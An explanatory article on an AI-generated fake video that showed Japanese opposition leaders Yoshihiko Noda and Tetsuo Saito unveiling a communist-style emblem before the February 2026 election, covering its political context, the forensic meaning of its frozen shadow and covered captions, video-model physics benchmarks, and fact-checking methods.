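# The fake video of Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito with a communist-style party logo (Japan, 2026)

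## What the video showed and whom it targeted

In the weeks before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, an AI-generated video circulated online showing two opposition politicians, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, with a red emblem in the style of Chinese Communist Party imagery. The video presented the emblem as the logo of the party the two men had just founded and were leading. The party was real, but the emblem was not its logo, and the scene never took place.

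Noda, prime minister from 2011 to 2012, led the Constitutional Democratic Party, then the largest opposition party. Saito headed Komeito, a smaller party with roots in the Buddhist lay movement Soka Gakkai. In January 2026 the two parties combined their members in the 465-seat House of Representatives, the lower and more powerful house of Japan's parliament. Noda and Saito became co-leaders of the new party, the Centrist Reform Alliance. Both men also appeared in another AI fake, the dancing video. Someone altered the party's election broadcast so that they appeared to dance together, The Star's *Japan election* (2026) reported.

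Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a prompt or a sample, such as a photograph of a politician. Output that passes for real is usually called a deepfake, which Furuta (2026), in *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか。日本にも参考になる『判定』の問題*, defines simply as a fake made with AI. He also uses a newer term, "AI slop", for low-quality AI content that people post in bulk. The logo video was probably both, because it contained visible production errors, called artifacts. A shadow stayed still when it should have moved, and a head overlapped the captions.

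Daisuke Furuta became editor of the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) in 2022. The JFC is a non-profit that began work in October of that year under an industry body, the Safer Internet Association. In each fact-check it publishes, the JFC states the circulating claim, sets out each step of the checking, gives a verdict and links to the evidence, so that readers can repeat the check.

### What is documented about the video

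Nearly everything known about the logo video comes from one newspaper article. On 7 February 2026, the day before the vote, the Japan Times published "In Japan, generative AI takes fake election news to new levels". It described a video in which the leaders of a new party unveiled a red logo reminiscent of Chinese Communist Party imagery. Two other outlets repeated parts of the article but added no independent information about the video. *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, from the technology news site The Decoder, has one sentence on the video, which mentions two unnamed party leaders and a "communist-style red logo". The digest in Business & Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026) includes the article's argument about platforms and money but omits the video.

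The descriptions match on the emblem's colour and what it resembled, but it is unclear from them what shapes it contained. The Chinese Communist Party's emblem is a gold hammer and sickle, which appears on a red background on the party's flag, and China's national flag has gold stars on red. The forger may have copied one of these designs or used only their colours, and "communist-style" could describe either.

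No author, posting date, original platform or view count has been found for the video, and neither has a fact-check devoted to it. The JFC alone published 25 fact-checks and six explainers on the election, according to editor 古田's slides, *ファクトチェックの実践と課題*. One explainer covers AI-made images and videos, but its title mentions elderly people cheering for the prime minister and centrists who start to dance, not a logo.

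The video was probably made after 15 January, when the two parties agreed to merge, because it is about their joint party, and it existed by 7 February, when the newspaper described it. It may therefore have appeared before the official campaign began on 27 January. Japan allows early voting up to the day before an election, and 46.5 per cent of those who took part in this one voted early, up from 37.5 per cent at the previous election, according to 明るい選挙推進協会's *ボーターズ* (2026), the magazine of a Japanese voter-education foundation. Anyone who first learned from the newspaper that the video was fake may well have voted already.

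The missing caption and account name also make it hard to judge the poster's intent. The natural reading of a scene in which two leaders unveil a logo is that Noda and Saito had chosen a communist emblem for their party, and so that the word "centrist" in its name was a cover for sympathy with Beijing. But the same footage, posted by an account known for parody or under an "AI-generated" label, would work as a crude joke about two politicians whom the poster considered soft on China. The political insinuation is the same either way, but the footage alone doesn't show whether the poster meant to deceive viewers.

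### The launch that the video imitated

The scene closely resembled a real event, the joint press conference on 16 January where Saito and Noda presented their new party. A photograph in Komeito's *New reformed-oriented centrist party to be called Centrist Reform Alliance* (2026) shows them side by side there. They unveiled the party's name, and Komeito's report describes that name and some of the policies to come, but not an emblem. According to Jiji Press' *CDP, Komeito Form New Party Called “Centrist Reform Alliance”* (2026), the press conference took place in the National Diet Building, the seat of parliament, and the leaders told reporters that they had already registered the party with the internal affairs ministry.

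Two familiar men had just stood together and presented something new, and Japanese news media had carried the pictures, so a forger only needed to swap what they presented. It very likely also helped that the Centrist Reform Alliance was only days old, because few voters can have had a firm memory of its logo. Many viewers would have noticed at once if the fake had instead given a red emblem to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955.

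The party had hardly any time to make itself known. Late on 9 January, news broke that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who leads the LDP, was considering dissolving the lower house as soon as parliament met. The merger followed within a week. Jiji Press' *New Centrist Party Launched with Over 170 Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the party formally launched on 22 January and that almost all of the two parties' lower house members joined, which made the Alliance the main opposition party from its first day. Takaichi dissolved the chamber on 23 January. The vote came 16 days later, one day fewer than in 2021 and the shortest such interval since the Second World War. Party members began explaining their policies in street speeches the day after the dissolution, and Jiji Press' *Voters Show Mixed Reactions to New Centrist Party’s Stump Speeches* (2026) found audiences divided over former rivals campaigning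 together.

The fake emblem implied nearly the opposite of how the party described itself. In its platform, the party (中道改革連合, 2026) warned of radical rhetoric from both the right and the left and promised to stand up to extremism. It described its guiding idea as a humanism that puts life and livelihoods first, and it rejected any politics that makes people serve the state or an ideology, a criticism that could also apply to one-party communist rule. At the 16 January press conference, Saito had similarly defended dialogue between countries at a time when, in his view, extremist forces were besieging democratic societies.

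The Alliance's policies contrasted even more sharply with the communist-style logo. The party based its foreign and defence policy on Japan's alliance with the United States. To make the merger possible, the Constitutional Democrats gave up their long-held position that the 2015 security laws were unconstitutional. Those laws let Japan use force in limited circumstances to defend an ally, and Beijing had criticised them. The Constitutional Democrats also accepted that nuclear power stations could restart under certain conditions. The founding of the party thus moved most of its members to the right, the opposite of what a viewer who believed the logo video would have concluded.

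### Why a communist emblem could hurt these two men

The emblem makes it easy to confuse two communist parties. The Chinese Communist Party rules China and allows no rival to compete for power. The Japanese Communist Party, founded in 1922, is a legal opposition party that contests elections and holds seats in the Diet. The two broke off relations in the 1960s and restored them only in 1998, and in 2020 the Japanese party revised its programme to condemn what it regards as Chinese hegemonism. A link to one is not evidence of a link to the other, but confusing them was useful to someone attacking Noda and Saito, because the Japanese party was part of the history of Noda's side and China was part of the history of Saito's.

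Before the 2021 lower house election, Yukio Edano, then leader of the Constitutional Democrats, agreed with the Japanese Communist Party that they would avoid running against each other in many constituencies. He also accepted limited Communist support from outside the cabinet if the opposition won. The LDP campaigned hard against the arrangement. The Constitutional Democrats lost seats, and Edano resigned. Noda was not the leader then, and when he took over in 2024 he ruled out governing with the Communists. The merger with Komeito, an old rival of the Communists in working-class city districts, distanced him further from them. But Japanese voters still knew the charge that the Constitutional Democrats were "the party that teamed up with the Communists", and a red emblem alone could remind them of it.

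Saito was open to attack over Komeito's ties to China. Daisaku Ikeda, then president of Soka Gakkai, called for normal relations with Beijing in 1968, when Japan still recognised the government in Taiwan. In 1972 Komeito's chairman, Yoshikatsu Takeiri, met the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai and brought China's terms back to Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka, who established diplomatic relations that September. Komeito has cultivated the connection ever since, and LDP prime ministers found it useful for decades. In April 2025 Saito travelled to Beijing with a letter to Xi Jinping from Shigeru Ishiba, Takaichi's predecessor. The connection became easier to hold against Komeito in October 2025, when the party left its coalition with the LDP after 26 years, citing political funding scandals and unease at the LDP's move to the right under Takaichi. Her supporters saw Komeito as ending a long partnership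 just as a prime minister with a firm line on China took office, and they could readily explain the split by the party's ties to Beijing, though this was unproven.

Then relations with China deteriorated sharply. On 7 November 2025 Takaichi told parliament that if China used force against Taiwan, it could threaten Japan's survival, the legal threshold for Japan to fight alongside an ally. She was answering Katsuya Okada, a senior Constitutional Democrat who later joined the Alliance. On 14 November China's foreign ministry urged its citizens not to travel to Japan. The dispute was continuing in June 2026, when Masamitsu Takahashi, a Jiji Press commentator writing in 明るい選挙推進協会's magazine, described Chinese pressure on Japan in a range of fields.

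False claims about China multiplied in the same weeks. Japan Fact-check Center's *ファクトチェック*, the running list of its checks, includes a post claiming that Kyoto hotel prices had collapsed after the remark, which had 3.39 million views by 1 December. Prices had in fact risen slightly. An image with 4.42 million views claimed to show the meals Japan would be reduced to if China stopped its food exports, but the meals came from an exercise about Japan importing no food from any country. A video claimed that the economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, had frozen all Chinese funds in Japan. She called it a complete fabrication, but some commenters were delighted by it. None of these posts concerned Noda or Saito, but they show that by the time the Alliance was founded, dramatic stories about China had a large audience in Japan, and part of it readily believed them.

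Portraying an opponent as an agent of China was also an established election tactic. Moriyama (2025), in *An Analysis of Counter-Narratives to Disinformation in the 2018 Okinawa Gubernatorial Election*, studied a widely shared set of posts that portrayed Denny Tamaki, a candidate for governor of Okinawa, this way. The posts distorted facts, but Tamaki still won. Eight years later, the fake video made the accusation through footage in which Noda and Saito appeared to confirm it by standing next to the emblem. Unlike footage, a written accusation has to include some reason, which readers can look up.

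The emblem is not a reliable clue to who made the video. Furuta, in the same issue of 明るい選挙推進協会's magazine, notes press reports of a campaign against Takaichi by China-linked accounts during this period. The logo video does not fit that pattern, because it attacked her main opponents by making an association with China look shameful. A domestic author who disliked the Alliance is therefore the more obvious guess, but it is still only a guess. People also make such clips for advertising money, without any political motive.

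### The election result and the end of the party

The Alliance lost heavily in the election, falling from 167 seats to 49, while the LDP won 316, more than two thirds of the chamber on its own. Only seven Alliance candidates won single-seat constituencies. The number of members from the Constitutional Democratic side fell from 144 to 21. The number from Komeito rose from 21 to 28 because Komeito had pulled out of the constituencies and its candidates ran on the party lists, which supplied 42 of the Alliance's 49 seats.

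There is no evidence that the logo video contributed to this, and there are larger, obvious causes. Takahashi's analysis starts with Takaichi's popularity. Her cabinet had an approval rating of around 70 per cent, and she turned the election into a vote of confidence by promising to resign if she lost. Opposition parties also ran against one another in many constituencies. In the proportional vote the Alliance took 18.23 per cent, down from the roughly 32 per cent that the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito had together taken in 2024. Takahashi attributes most of that drop to liberal supporters of the Constitutional Democrats, who left over the concessions on security and nuclear power. If he is right, most of the voters who left thought the party had moved too far to the right, so a communist emblem is unlikely to have driven them away.

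Polling from the campaign supports the same conclusion. Masao Matsumoto of Saitama University, also writing for 明るい選挙推進協会, reports on a survey of more than 260,000 respondents. The share who intended to vote for the Alliance in their constituency was 12 per cent on 28 and 29 January, 12 per cent a few days later and 14 per cent between 3 and 5 February. Over the same days the LDP rose from 23 to 31 per cent, and undecided voters went elsewhere rather than to the Alliance. The Alliance's support was low from the start and did not fall, so there is no drop that the fake video could explain. These figures cannot isolate the effect of one clip, however, and the party might have gained a little more without it.

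Noda and Saito announced their resignations the day after the vote. Junya Ogawa succeeded them, and a notice from the internal affairs ministry (総務省), *政治資金規正法に基づく政治団体の届出事項の異動の届出* (2026), lists him as the party's registered representative from 13 February. The two founding parties' members in the upper house and local assemblies were supposed to join later. After the defeat, those Constitutional Democrats hesitated, and on 28 August their leader, Shunichi Mizuoka, announced that they would not merge. Komeito then decided not to merge either. On 9 September the Alliance announced that it would disband, and by 17 September it had in effect ceased to exist. The former Komeito members returned to Komeito, and most of the others formed the Democratic Reform Party. One member, Sō Watanabe, stayed to settle the Alliance's unpaid bills.

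## What the still shadow and the covered captions prove

The available description of the logo video's two errors, the still shadow and the head over the captions, is too brief to show whether the shadow and head were Noda's or Saito's, what the captions contained, or whether the clip had other faults.

It is also unclear who spotted the errors. The Decoder doesn't mention them, and no fact-check of the video is known. The observation may come from other press coverage, since Furuta's slides count 71 articles on the election by other fact-checking organisations and major media, on top of the JFC's 31. Someone may also have confused the logo video with the dancing video, which began as a party broadcast. Such broadcasts often have captions, and dancing could easily move a head across a caption and leave a shadow behind. No frame of the logo video showing either error has surfaced, so both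 clues are useful only if a second-hand description is right.

### Why a head cannot cover a caption

Subtitles, name labels and headlines in a news clip are normally caption overlays. The camera films the scene first, and an editor or a graphics system lays the text over the finished picture afterwards. For each pixel, the software calculates

result = a × text + (1 − a) × footage

Here "text" and "footage" are brightness values between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a is the caption's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Colour video repeats the calculation for red, green and blue. When a = 1, the footage term drops out and the result is the colour of the text, so the speaker cannot cover the caption by moving.

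Suppose that a white letter (255) lies over a speaker's dark hair (30). In real footage the pixel is 1 × 255 + 0 × 30 = 255, so the letter stays white. In a fake where the head covers the letter, the same pixel is 30. Rearranging the rule gives the opacity that would produce this value:

a = (result − footage) / (text − footage) = (30 − 30) / (255 − 30) = 0

The caption would have to be solid beside the head and absent inside its outline, and the gap would have to follow the head from frame to frame. Ordinary captioning software doesn't do this, because it sets the opacity of the lettering without regard to where anyone's head is.

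A translucent caption would not explain why letters disappear behind the head. At an opacity of 0.8, white text over the same hair gives 0.8 × 255 + 0.2 × 30 = 210, a slightly greyer white. Even at 0.5 the result is about 143, far brighter than hair. Video compression blurs the edges of letters and shifts brightness values, but it does not normally replace whole strokes with hair. But one dark pixel proves little, because Japanese television captions often have dark outlines. The error is convincing evidence only if whole parts of letters disappear behind the head.

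If that happened in the logo video, the captions were already in the picture when the head moved in front of them. In a captioned news clip, the text is added after the movement is filmed. So nobody added the logo video's captions as a last step, because they would have covered the head.

### Why a shadow has to move

Shadows follow an equally simple rule. Imagine a small lamp L metres from a wall and a person standing between them, p metres from the wall. Light travels in a straight line from the lamp past the edge of the person's head to the wall. It covers a distance of L − p towards the wall before it reaches the head and the full distance L before it reaches the wall. Sideways distances grow in the same proportion, so if the person steps sideways by s, the shadow moves by

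s × L / (L − p)

If a lamp is 4 metres from a wall and a person standing 1 metre from the wall steps 10 centimetres sideways, the shadow moves 10 × 4/3, or about 13 centimetres. The lamp is always farther from the wall than from the person, so the shadow always moves farther than the person does. If the light is very far away, like the sun, the two move almost the same distance. No fixed lamp, wherever it is placed, would keep the shadow still during a sideways step.

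The movement is large enough to see on a phone. Suppose the camera is 6 metres from the wall and 5 metres from the person. Because the wall is further away, the shadow's movement of 13.3 centimetres looks the same as 11.1 centimetres at the person's distance. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 3 metres at the person's distance, the head moves 64 pixels across the picture and the shadow moves 71.

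The rule covers only sideways and up-and-down movement. Someone who leans towards the lamp changes the size of the shadow but hardly its position. In the same room, a head 16 centimetres wide casts a shadow about 21.3 centimetres wide, and leaning 10 centimetres towards the lamp widens it to about 22.1. If the lamp is next to the camera, as it often is at press conferences, a speaker who nods at the audience casts an almost steady shadow. Talking or turning the head on the spot also changes the shadow little. The description of the logo video doesn't give the distance or direction of the person's movement, and the still shadow is much weaker evidence if the movement was only a nod.

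### How one still picture could produce both errors

Nobody has admitted to making the logo video, so any account of how it was made is an inference. The most likely method is image-to-video generation, in which the forger supplies one still picture and the AI generates the frames that follow. Both errors are typical of that method.

The forger would first need a picture of the two men with the red emblem. Photographs and television images of their press conference on 16 January were easy to find, and an image generator could have added the emblem. If the picture was a screenshot from a news programme, it already included the broadcaster's caption. A screenshot is a single grid of coloured pixels, with no separate layer for the text and no record of what the camera filmed underneath, how far the men were from the wall or where the lamp was.

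The video model then compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, where each cell typically represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Most current models work by diffusion. They fill the later frames with random noise and remove it in a series of passes, each guided by the still picture and a written prompt, perhaps "two men unveil a logo". Finally, the model converts the numbers back into pixels.

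A model learns to do this from a huge number of real clips. During training, developers add noise to a clip, have the model restore it, and adjust the model to reduce the difference between its output and the original. This teaches the model which pictures tend to follow which. The model never calculates the path of a ray of light or evaluates L / (L − p). It may still move a shadow correctly because shadows in the training clips moved correctly, but the training does not guarantee that.

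A shadow on a wall is particularly easy for a video model to get wrong. Walls rarely change in real footage, so repeating the wall from the previous frame is usually a good prediction, and a soft shadow looks much like a stain or a patch of darker paint. Training also penalises the mistake lightly. A common measure of error is the squared difference in brightness. If the shadow darkens the wall by 20 levels, each pixel of a frozen shadow adds 20², or 400, to the error. Putting dark hair (brightness 30) where pale wall (230) should be adds 200², or 40,000, which is a hundred times as much. Real systems usually measure the error on a compressed form of the video, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a model can learn to move heads well long before it learns to move faint shadows.

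The covered caption has a different cause. Training clips contain many captions that stay on top of everything, and a model often learns to keep such text in place. But the clips also show people walking in front of shop signs, posters and banners. When a head moves towards white lettering in a flat picture, the letters could plausibly stay in front or be covered, and the model sometimes draws the hair over them. It must then redraw the letters when the head moves away, and their shape may change.

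Lettering is a weak point in AI images because the compression can damage its thin strokes, and a small mistake can turn one letter into another. In November 2025 the Japan Fact-check Center examined an image, viewed over 11 million times, of a burning warehouse belonging to Temu, a Chinese online shop. One sign on the building read "TEHU", and the pattern on a square, logo-like sign was unrecognisable. Even simple designs can go wrong. Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026), published on 30 November, identified a clip as AI-made partly because the St George's Cross, a plain red cross on white, was drawn incorrectly. The clip's sound also had glitches. Visible errors were still exposing some fakes almost ten months after the Japanese election.

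Other forgers have clearly started from stills. In late October 2025 a fake video went viral that showed Zhang Haidi, a Chinese writer paralysed since the age of five, standing up from her wheelchair. Annie Lab's *Video of Zhang Haidi standing from a wheelchair is AI-generated* (2026) matched a frame of it to a 2012 Xinhua news agency photograph of her in the wheelchair at a UN event. In August 2026 an X account with over 228,000 followers posted a fake clip in which a uniformed man tries to take a selfie with Ri Sol Ju, the wife of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Annie Lab's *Video of man taking a selfie with Ri Sol Ju is manipulated* (2026) concluded that the footage was probably based on photographs of the couple's visit to a catfish farm in 2018.

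No one has found the equivalent picture for the logo video. The forger could also have used text-to-video generation, which needs only a written description. The model would then have drawn the captions itself as part of the scene, so the head could still have covered them. A captioned news picture is the simpler explanation, because it would already contain two recognisable faces, a wall with a shadow and a line of text.

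The clip's length would be another useful clue, but no one recorded it. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, examined footage of a supposed pro-Palestinian demonstration in Japan for Full Fact's *Video shared with claims it shows a large 'pro-Palestine' demo in Japan*. He listed as one sign of AI that each clip lasted under eight seconds, which he called typical of current generators. That clue becomes outdated quickly, though. OpenAI's Sora 2 could already make 15-second clips in October 2025, and an editor can join several short clips into a longer video.

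### How video models score on physical consistency

Researchers have measured how often video models break physical rules. The test closest to the logo video's situation is Physics-IQ, from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp, Swersky and colleagues, 2025). In it, a model must continue a real video from its beginning. The scenes involve optics, solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, magnetism and thermodynamics.

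The researchers staged 66 scenes and filmed two takes of each from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives up to the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that segment if it accepts only a still image, and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos, and how closely their pixels match. A frozen shadow would lower the score because the real video has movement where the generated one has none.

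Real events never repeat exactly, so the researchers used the difference between the two takes as their standard. A score of 100 per cent means a generated video is as close to the real one as a second real take would be. The best model in the original study scored 29.5 per cent.

Several models were tested both with a single still and with a few seconds of video. The scores for MAGI-1, a later model that the Chinese company Sand AI released in April 2025, come from the company itself.

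| Model | Score from one still picture | Score from several seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| Sora (OpenAI) | 10.0% | – |
| Runway Gen-3 | 22.8% | – |
| Lumiere (Google) | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| VideoPoet (Google) | 20.3% | 29.5% |
| MAGI-1 (Sand AI) | 30.2% | 56.0% |

All three models tested with both a still and a few seconds of video scored lower from the still, and MAGI-1 lost almost half its score. Video shows which way things are moving and which dark patches move with which people. A still doesn't show either, so a forger who animates a photograph is using these models in their weaker mode.

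Sora's result matters most for judging fakes by eye, because its videos looked the most realistic in the study but had the lowest physics score. Motamed and colleagues gave another AI model pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. With Sora's videos it was right only 55.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. A clip can therefore have convincing skin, cloth and lighting in every frame and still get the movement between frames wrong.

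In VideoPhy-2, a second test from 2025, human judges watched generated clips of around 200 actions, many of them sports or the handling of objects. They rated whether each clip matched its prompt and obeyed everyday physics. On the harder prompts, the best model's clips did both only 22 per cent of the time.

Scores have risen quickly since then. At a Physics-IQ competition held with a computer vision conference in October 2025, the winning team reached 62.6 per cent. Its system generated several possible continuations and used a second model to steer towards the physically plausible ones. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, could often draw reflections in a mirrored ball and the distorted view through a glass one, although its developers had not trained it specifically for either. *Physics-IQ Verified*, the successor to the original test, followed in June 2026. Physion, an older test in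 the same line of research, compares the physical predictions of machines with those of people.

None of these tests measures how often a shadow freezes or a head covers a caption, so they don't give an error rate for the logo video. They do make both errors unsurprising in a clip from January or early February 2026, particularly one made from a photograph with a cheap or older tool. Such an error is still evidence that a video is fake, but as models improve, the absence of errors becomes weaker evidence that a video is real.

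### Innocent explanations for the shadow

Real footage can contain things that look like AI errors. In July 2026 social media users claimed that garbled newspaper text in a photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell proved the image was AI-generated. Media Bias Fact Check's *Does garbled newspaper text prove Mitch McConnell's photograph was AI-generated?* (2026) rated the claim false. Enlarging the original showed only blurred print, without the sharply drawn nonsense letters typical of AI images. The print was blurred because the camera had not captured the page in enough detail. The still shadow and the covered captions in the logo video need the same scrutiny.

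Diffuse light can explain a missing or very faint shadow, but it cannot explain a distinct one that stays in place. A large lamp blurs a shadow's edge over a width of w × p / (L − p), where w is the width of the lamp. In the room from the earlier example, a studio light 120 centimetres wide gives a blur of 120 × 1/3, or 40 centimetres. That is almost twice the width of the head's shadow, so the wall has no clear dark shape on it.

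Using several lamps doesn't keep a shadow still either. Each lamp casts its own shadow, which moves according to that lamp's distance from the wall. The shadows are paler, though, because the other lamps light the area that one lamp misses. With four equal lamps, each shadow loses only a quarter of the light. Platforms shrink videos by storing mainly the changes between frames, and a heavily compressed copy may drop a slight change in brightness and repeat the old patch of wall. A pale shadow can then appear frozen in genuine footage.

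The most serious alternative is that a fixed object cast the shadow. Press conferences have lecterns, microphones and flag stands, and Saito was standing beside Noda. If the shadow behind Noda came from a flag or from Saito, it should have stayed where it was when Noda moved. Forensic analysts can often determine what cast a shadow by drawing lines from points on the shadow through the matching points on the object that might have cast it. With a single small lamp, the lines for every object and its shadow should meet at the lamp's position in the picture. If the lines for the supposed source miss that point, something else cast the shadow. This method needs a sharp frame and a recognisable feature such as an ear or a shoulder, and no such frame of the logo video is available.

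### Innocent explanations for the captions

In real footage, a speaker's head can cover text that is physically in the room, such as the banners with a name or slogan that parties often hang behind speakers. When the camera moves, a banner shifts with the wall, while a caption overlay stays in the same place on the screen. When the camera is on a tripod, shadows are a better test, because a speaker's shadow can fall across a banner but never across an overlay. Text that changes as someone speaks is almost certainly a caption.

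Broadcasters and editors can also put people in front of graphics on purpose. Weather presenters appear in front of computer-generated maps. In American football broadcasts, a yellow line on the field appears to run beneath the players' feet. Several phone apps can automatically cut out a person and place a large title behind the head. All of these use software that finds the person's outline and sets a to 0 inside it, as the caption rule requires for a head to cover text.

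Such effects suit titles and scenery but make no sense for subtitles, which viewers need to read in full. A head in front of a large decorative heading could be an ordinary design choice, but a head in front of a subtitle would be very hard to explain innocently. The word "caption" may cover both kinds of text here. If the original observation was in Japanese, it may have used *teroppu*, a general term for on-screen text that includes subtitles, name labels and decorative headings.

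### How strong the clues are

The caption error is stronger evidence than the shadow error. If the text was a subtitle or a name label and whole letters disappeared behind a head, the clip cannot be an ordinary captioned recording. Someone either generated the scene with the text in it or deliberately layered the person over the text, which makes little sense for text that people are supposed to read. The shadow error alone is moderate evidence. It would be strong if the shadow was distinct, clearly belonged to the person who moved, and stayed still while that person moved sideways, but the description confirms none of these details.

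Together the clues are more convincing than either one alone, because most innocent explanations cover only one of them. A flag stand could explain the still shadow, for example, and a phone app's title effect could explain the covered captions. A virtual studio could explain both, because its software places a live speaker in front of a prepared background. If that background contains text and a painted shadow, the speaker's head will cover the text and the shadow will never move. The two clues are therefore not fully independent, and multiplying their strengths would overstate the evidence. But a virtual studio is an unlikely setting for the launch of a party whose leaders had presented it to reporters in the Diet building.

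The still shadow and the covered captions are at most evidence of how the clip was made. They fit AI generation best, but a patient editor could produce both errors by hand, by cutting a man out of one picture and moving him across another. Neither error helps establish whether the emblem was the party's real logo, because an AI-made advertisement with the genuine logo could have the same faults.

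Fact-checkers have a firmer case when they can also find the original footage. In *Video Does NOT Show Kim Jong Un's Wife Ri Sol Ju Falling* (3 December 2026), Lead Stories examined a clip in which Ri appeared to fall during a visit to China. The clip had visual inconsistencies common in AI video, and Lead Stories also had the original recording, in which she did not fall. For the logo video, no one has yet identified a recording or photograph that the forger altered.

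## How to check such a video when no error is visible

Even a flawless copy of the logo video would contain the claim that Noda and Saito had presented a red emblem as their party's logo. Anyone can test that claim without knowing whether AI produced the footage. In September 2026 the JFC wrote about disaster clips that might or might not have been deepfakes. It could establish that the clips showed earlier events, which was enough to reject the claims attached to them.

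Genuine footage can also mislead, and searching it for artifacts won't expose a false description. In July 2026 an English-language post on X claimed that a video showed former prime minister Yukio Hatoyama bowing to the Chinese Communist Party. The JFC identified it as 2015 footage of Hatoyama apologising to Korean independence activists at a former prison in Seoul.

### Tracing the clip to its source

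The earliest post is the best place to start, because it has the poster's own caption, account name and any "AI-generated" label. Copies often lose all of these. *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video Of Democratic Virginia Governor* (Thompson, 2026) traced one fake to the account of the county Republican committee that published it. In the clip, Governor Abigail Spanberger appeared to promise, with a sinister smile, never to take voters' guns. An AI tool had animated two portrait photographs of her from 2023.

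On X, the link to a post reveals when it went up, even if the author has since deleted it. Each link contains a post number, which converts to a time in milliseconds since the start of 1970:

time = (post number ÷ 4,194,304, ignoring the remainder) + 1,288,834,974,657

The number in an X post's link can be converted to the time it was posted. In August 2026 the JFC examined a fake campaign poster from Okinawa and linked to several copies. Two of them, numbered 2090750841879945306 and 2091071387788251577, were posted at 19:40 on 21 August and 16:54 on 22 August, Japan time. If anyone kept an X link to the logo video, the same calculation would show when that post was made.

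The oldest copy a search finds may not be the first, and the first poster may not have made the clip. One archive that might help is the 3,518,661 pieces of election material that GMOブランドセキュリティ, a brand-protection company, collected from X, TikTok and Facebook between 27 January and 7 February for its report *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026). The company searched for 1,391 terms, including the names of parties and candidates. The archive could include a copy of the logo video, unless the video circulated only on YouTube or before the campaign officially began.

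The next check is a search for the original picture. A checker pauses the video, saves several frames and runs each through a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online. The opening frame is the most promising, because a clip made from a still usually begins with something very close to it. Cropping out the emblem and captions also helps, since the original may have had neither. A press photograph of the two men in the same pose without the emblem would show that someone had added it. The JFC used this method on a group photograph of the June 2026 G7 summit from which Prime Minister Takaichi was missing, and found that she was in the original.

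Finding no match proves little, because an AI-generated scene may have no original photograph to find. The search tool can also describe a fake as real. After a knife attack on a British train, Google Lens produced an AI-written overview that described a fake image as a still from a BBC report and linked to a BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). The evidence is in the matching pages, so a checker has to open them rather than rely on the overview.

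The most direct check is to compare the emblem in the video with the party's own logo on its website, posters and leaflets. Copies of the website archived in January and February 2026 are better evidence than the live site, because the Alliance has disbanded and nobody can have edited the copies since. The video can also be compared with a full recording of the 16 January press conference, including the leaders' clothes, the background and the order of events. If all of these matched but the emblem was missing from the recording, that would show the video was fake. The recording could not rule out a separate unveiling on another day.

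A checker can also ask the party. Its denial would be stronger evidence about a logo than about, say, a secretly filmed insult, which politicians have an obvious motive to deny. The party decides what its logo is and needs the public to recognise it, so it could hardly deny the real one while printing it on posters. However, the campaign was so short that there was little time for a press office to reply and a fact-checker to publish, and anyone asking today would have to contact the party's former leaders.

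The last check is for independent coverage. When the largest opposition party unveils its logo, reporters attend. Suppose at least one major news organisation would cover such an event 99 times out of 100. If a thorough search finds no report, the odds that the unveiling happened fall by a factor of 100, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability at about 1 per cent. This argument works only for public events. Ten websites that repeat one social media post count as a single report.

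### How the JFC selects, tests and rates a claim

The Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) chooses what to check by three criteria: how many people a claim affects, how serious the effect is, and how close the subject is to people's lives. It estimates the number of people affected partly from shares and views. It then separates fact from opinion. In its example, "It's cloudy. It looks like rain. I should take an umbrella", only the first sentence can be checked. By the same distinction, the JFC could check whether the emblem in the logo video was the Alliance's logo, but not whether the party was too friendly to Beijing.

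The JFC's check of a fake poster from Okinawa is a close model for the rest of the process. The poster showed Genta Koja, a candidate for governor, with the slogan "Create an Okinawa that serves the national interest". The apparent original had already disappeared, but several accounts had posted similar images, and the JFC gave the approaching election as its reason for checking. It found no such slogan on Koja's official site. A member of the prefectural assembly who worked with the campaign had publicly disowned the image, and the campaign told the JFC that it had not made the poster. Finally, an OpenAI tool detected an invisible watermark. The order of these checks matters because the candidate's site and the campaign's answer settled whether the poster was the campaign's, while the watermark showed only that AI had produced it.

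The JFC rates claims as accurate, almost accurate, baseless, inaccurate or false. "Baseless" suits a claim that has no supporting evidence but has not been disproved. The claim about the red emblem would most likely rate "false", since the real logo contradicts it. The JFC gave the Koja poster a written verdict instead of a rating, stating that the image was AI-generated and that the campaign had not made it. A committee of outside experts reviews the published checks for fairness and can recommend dismissing the editor.

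### What provenance marks can show

A provenance mark is a watermark or signed record of how someone made a file. Three systems are relevant to a video like this one, and they work quite differently.

Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly alters the pixels of an image or video as the AI generates it, leaving a pattern that viewers cannot see but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, copying preserves it, and Google designed it to survive cropping, filters and compression. Heavier processing, such as running the frames through another AI model, can still weaken it. Anyone has been able to use the SynthID Detector since 7 October 2026. Furuta reports that it covers tools from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao.

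Fewer AI tools used the SynthID watermark when the logo video appeared. OpenAI announced only in May 2026 that it would add SynthID to its images, but Google's video tools already used it. Hany Farid's team extracted the watermark from both the picture and the sound of a video, examined by Full Fact, that supposedly showed a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Japan. If the forger used a Google tool, a saved copy of the logo video might still test positive for SynthID.

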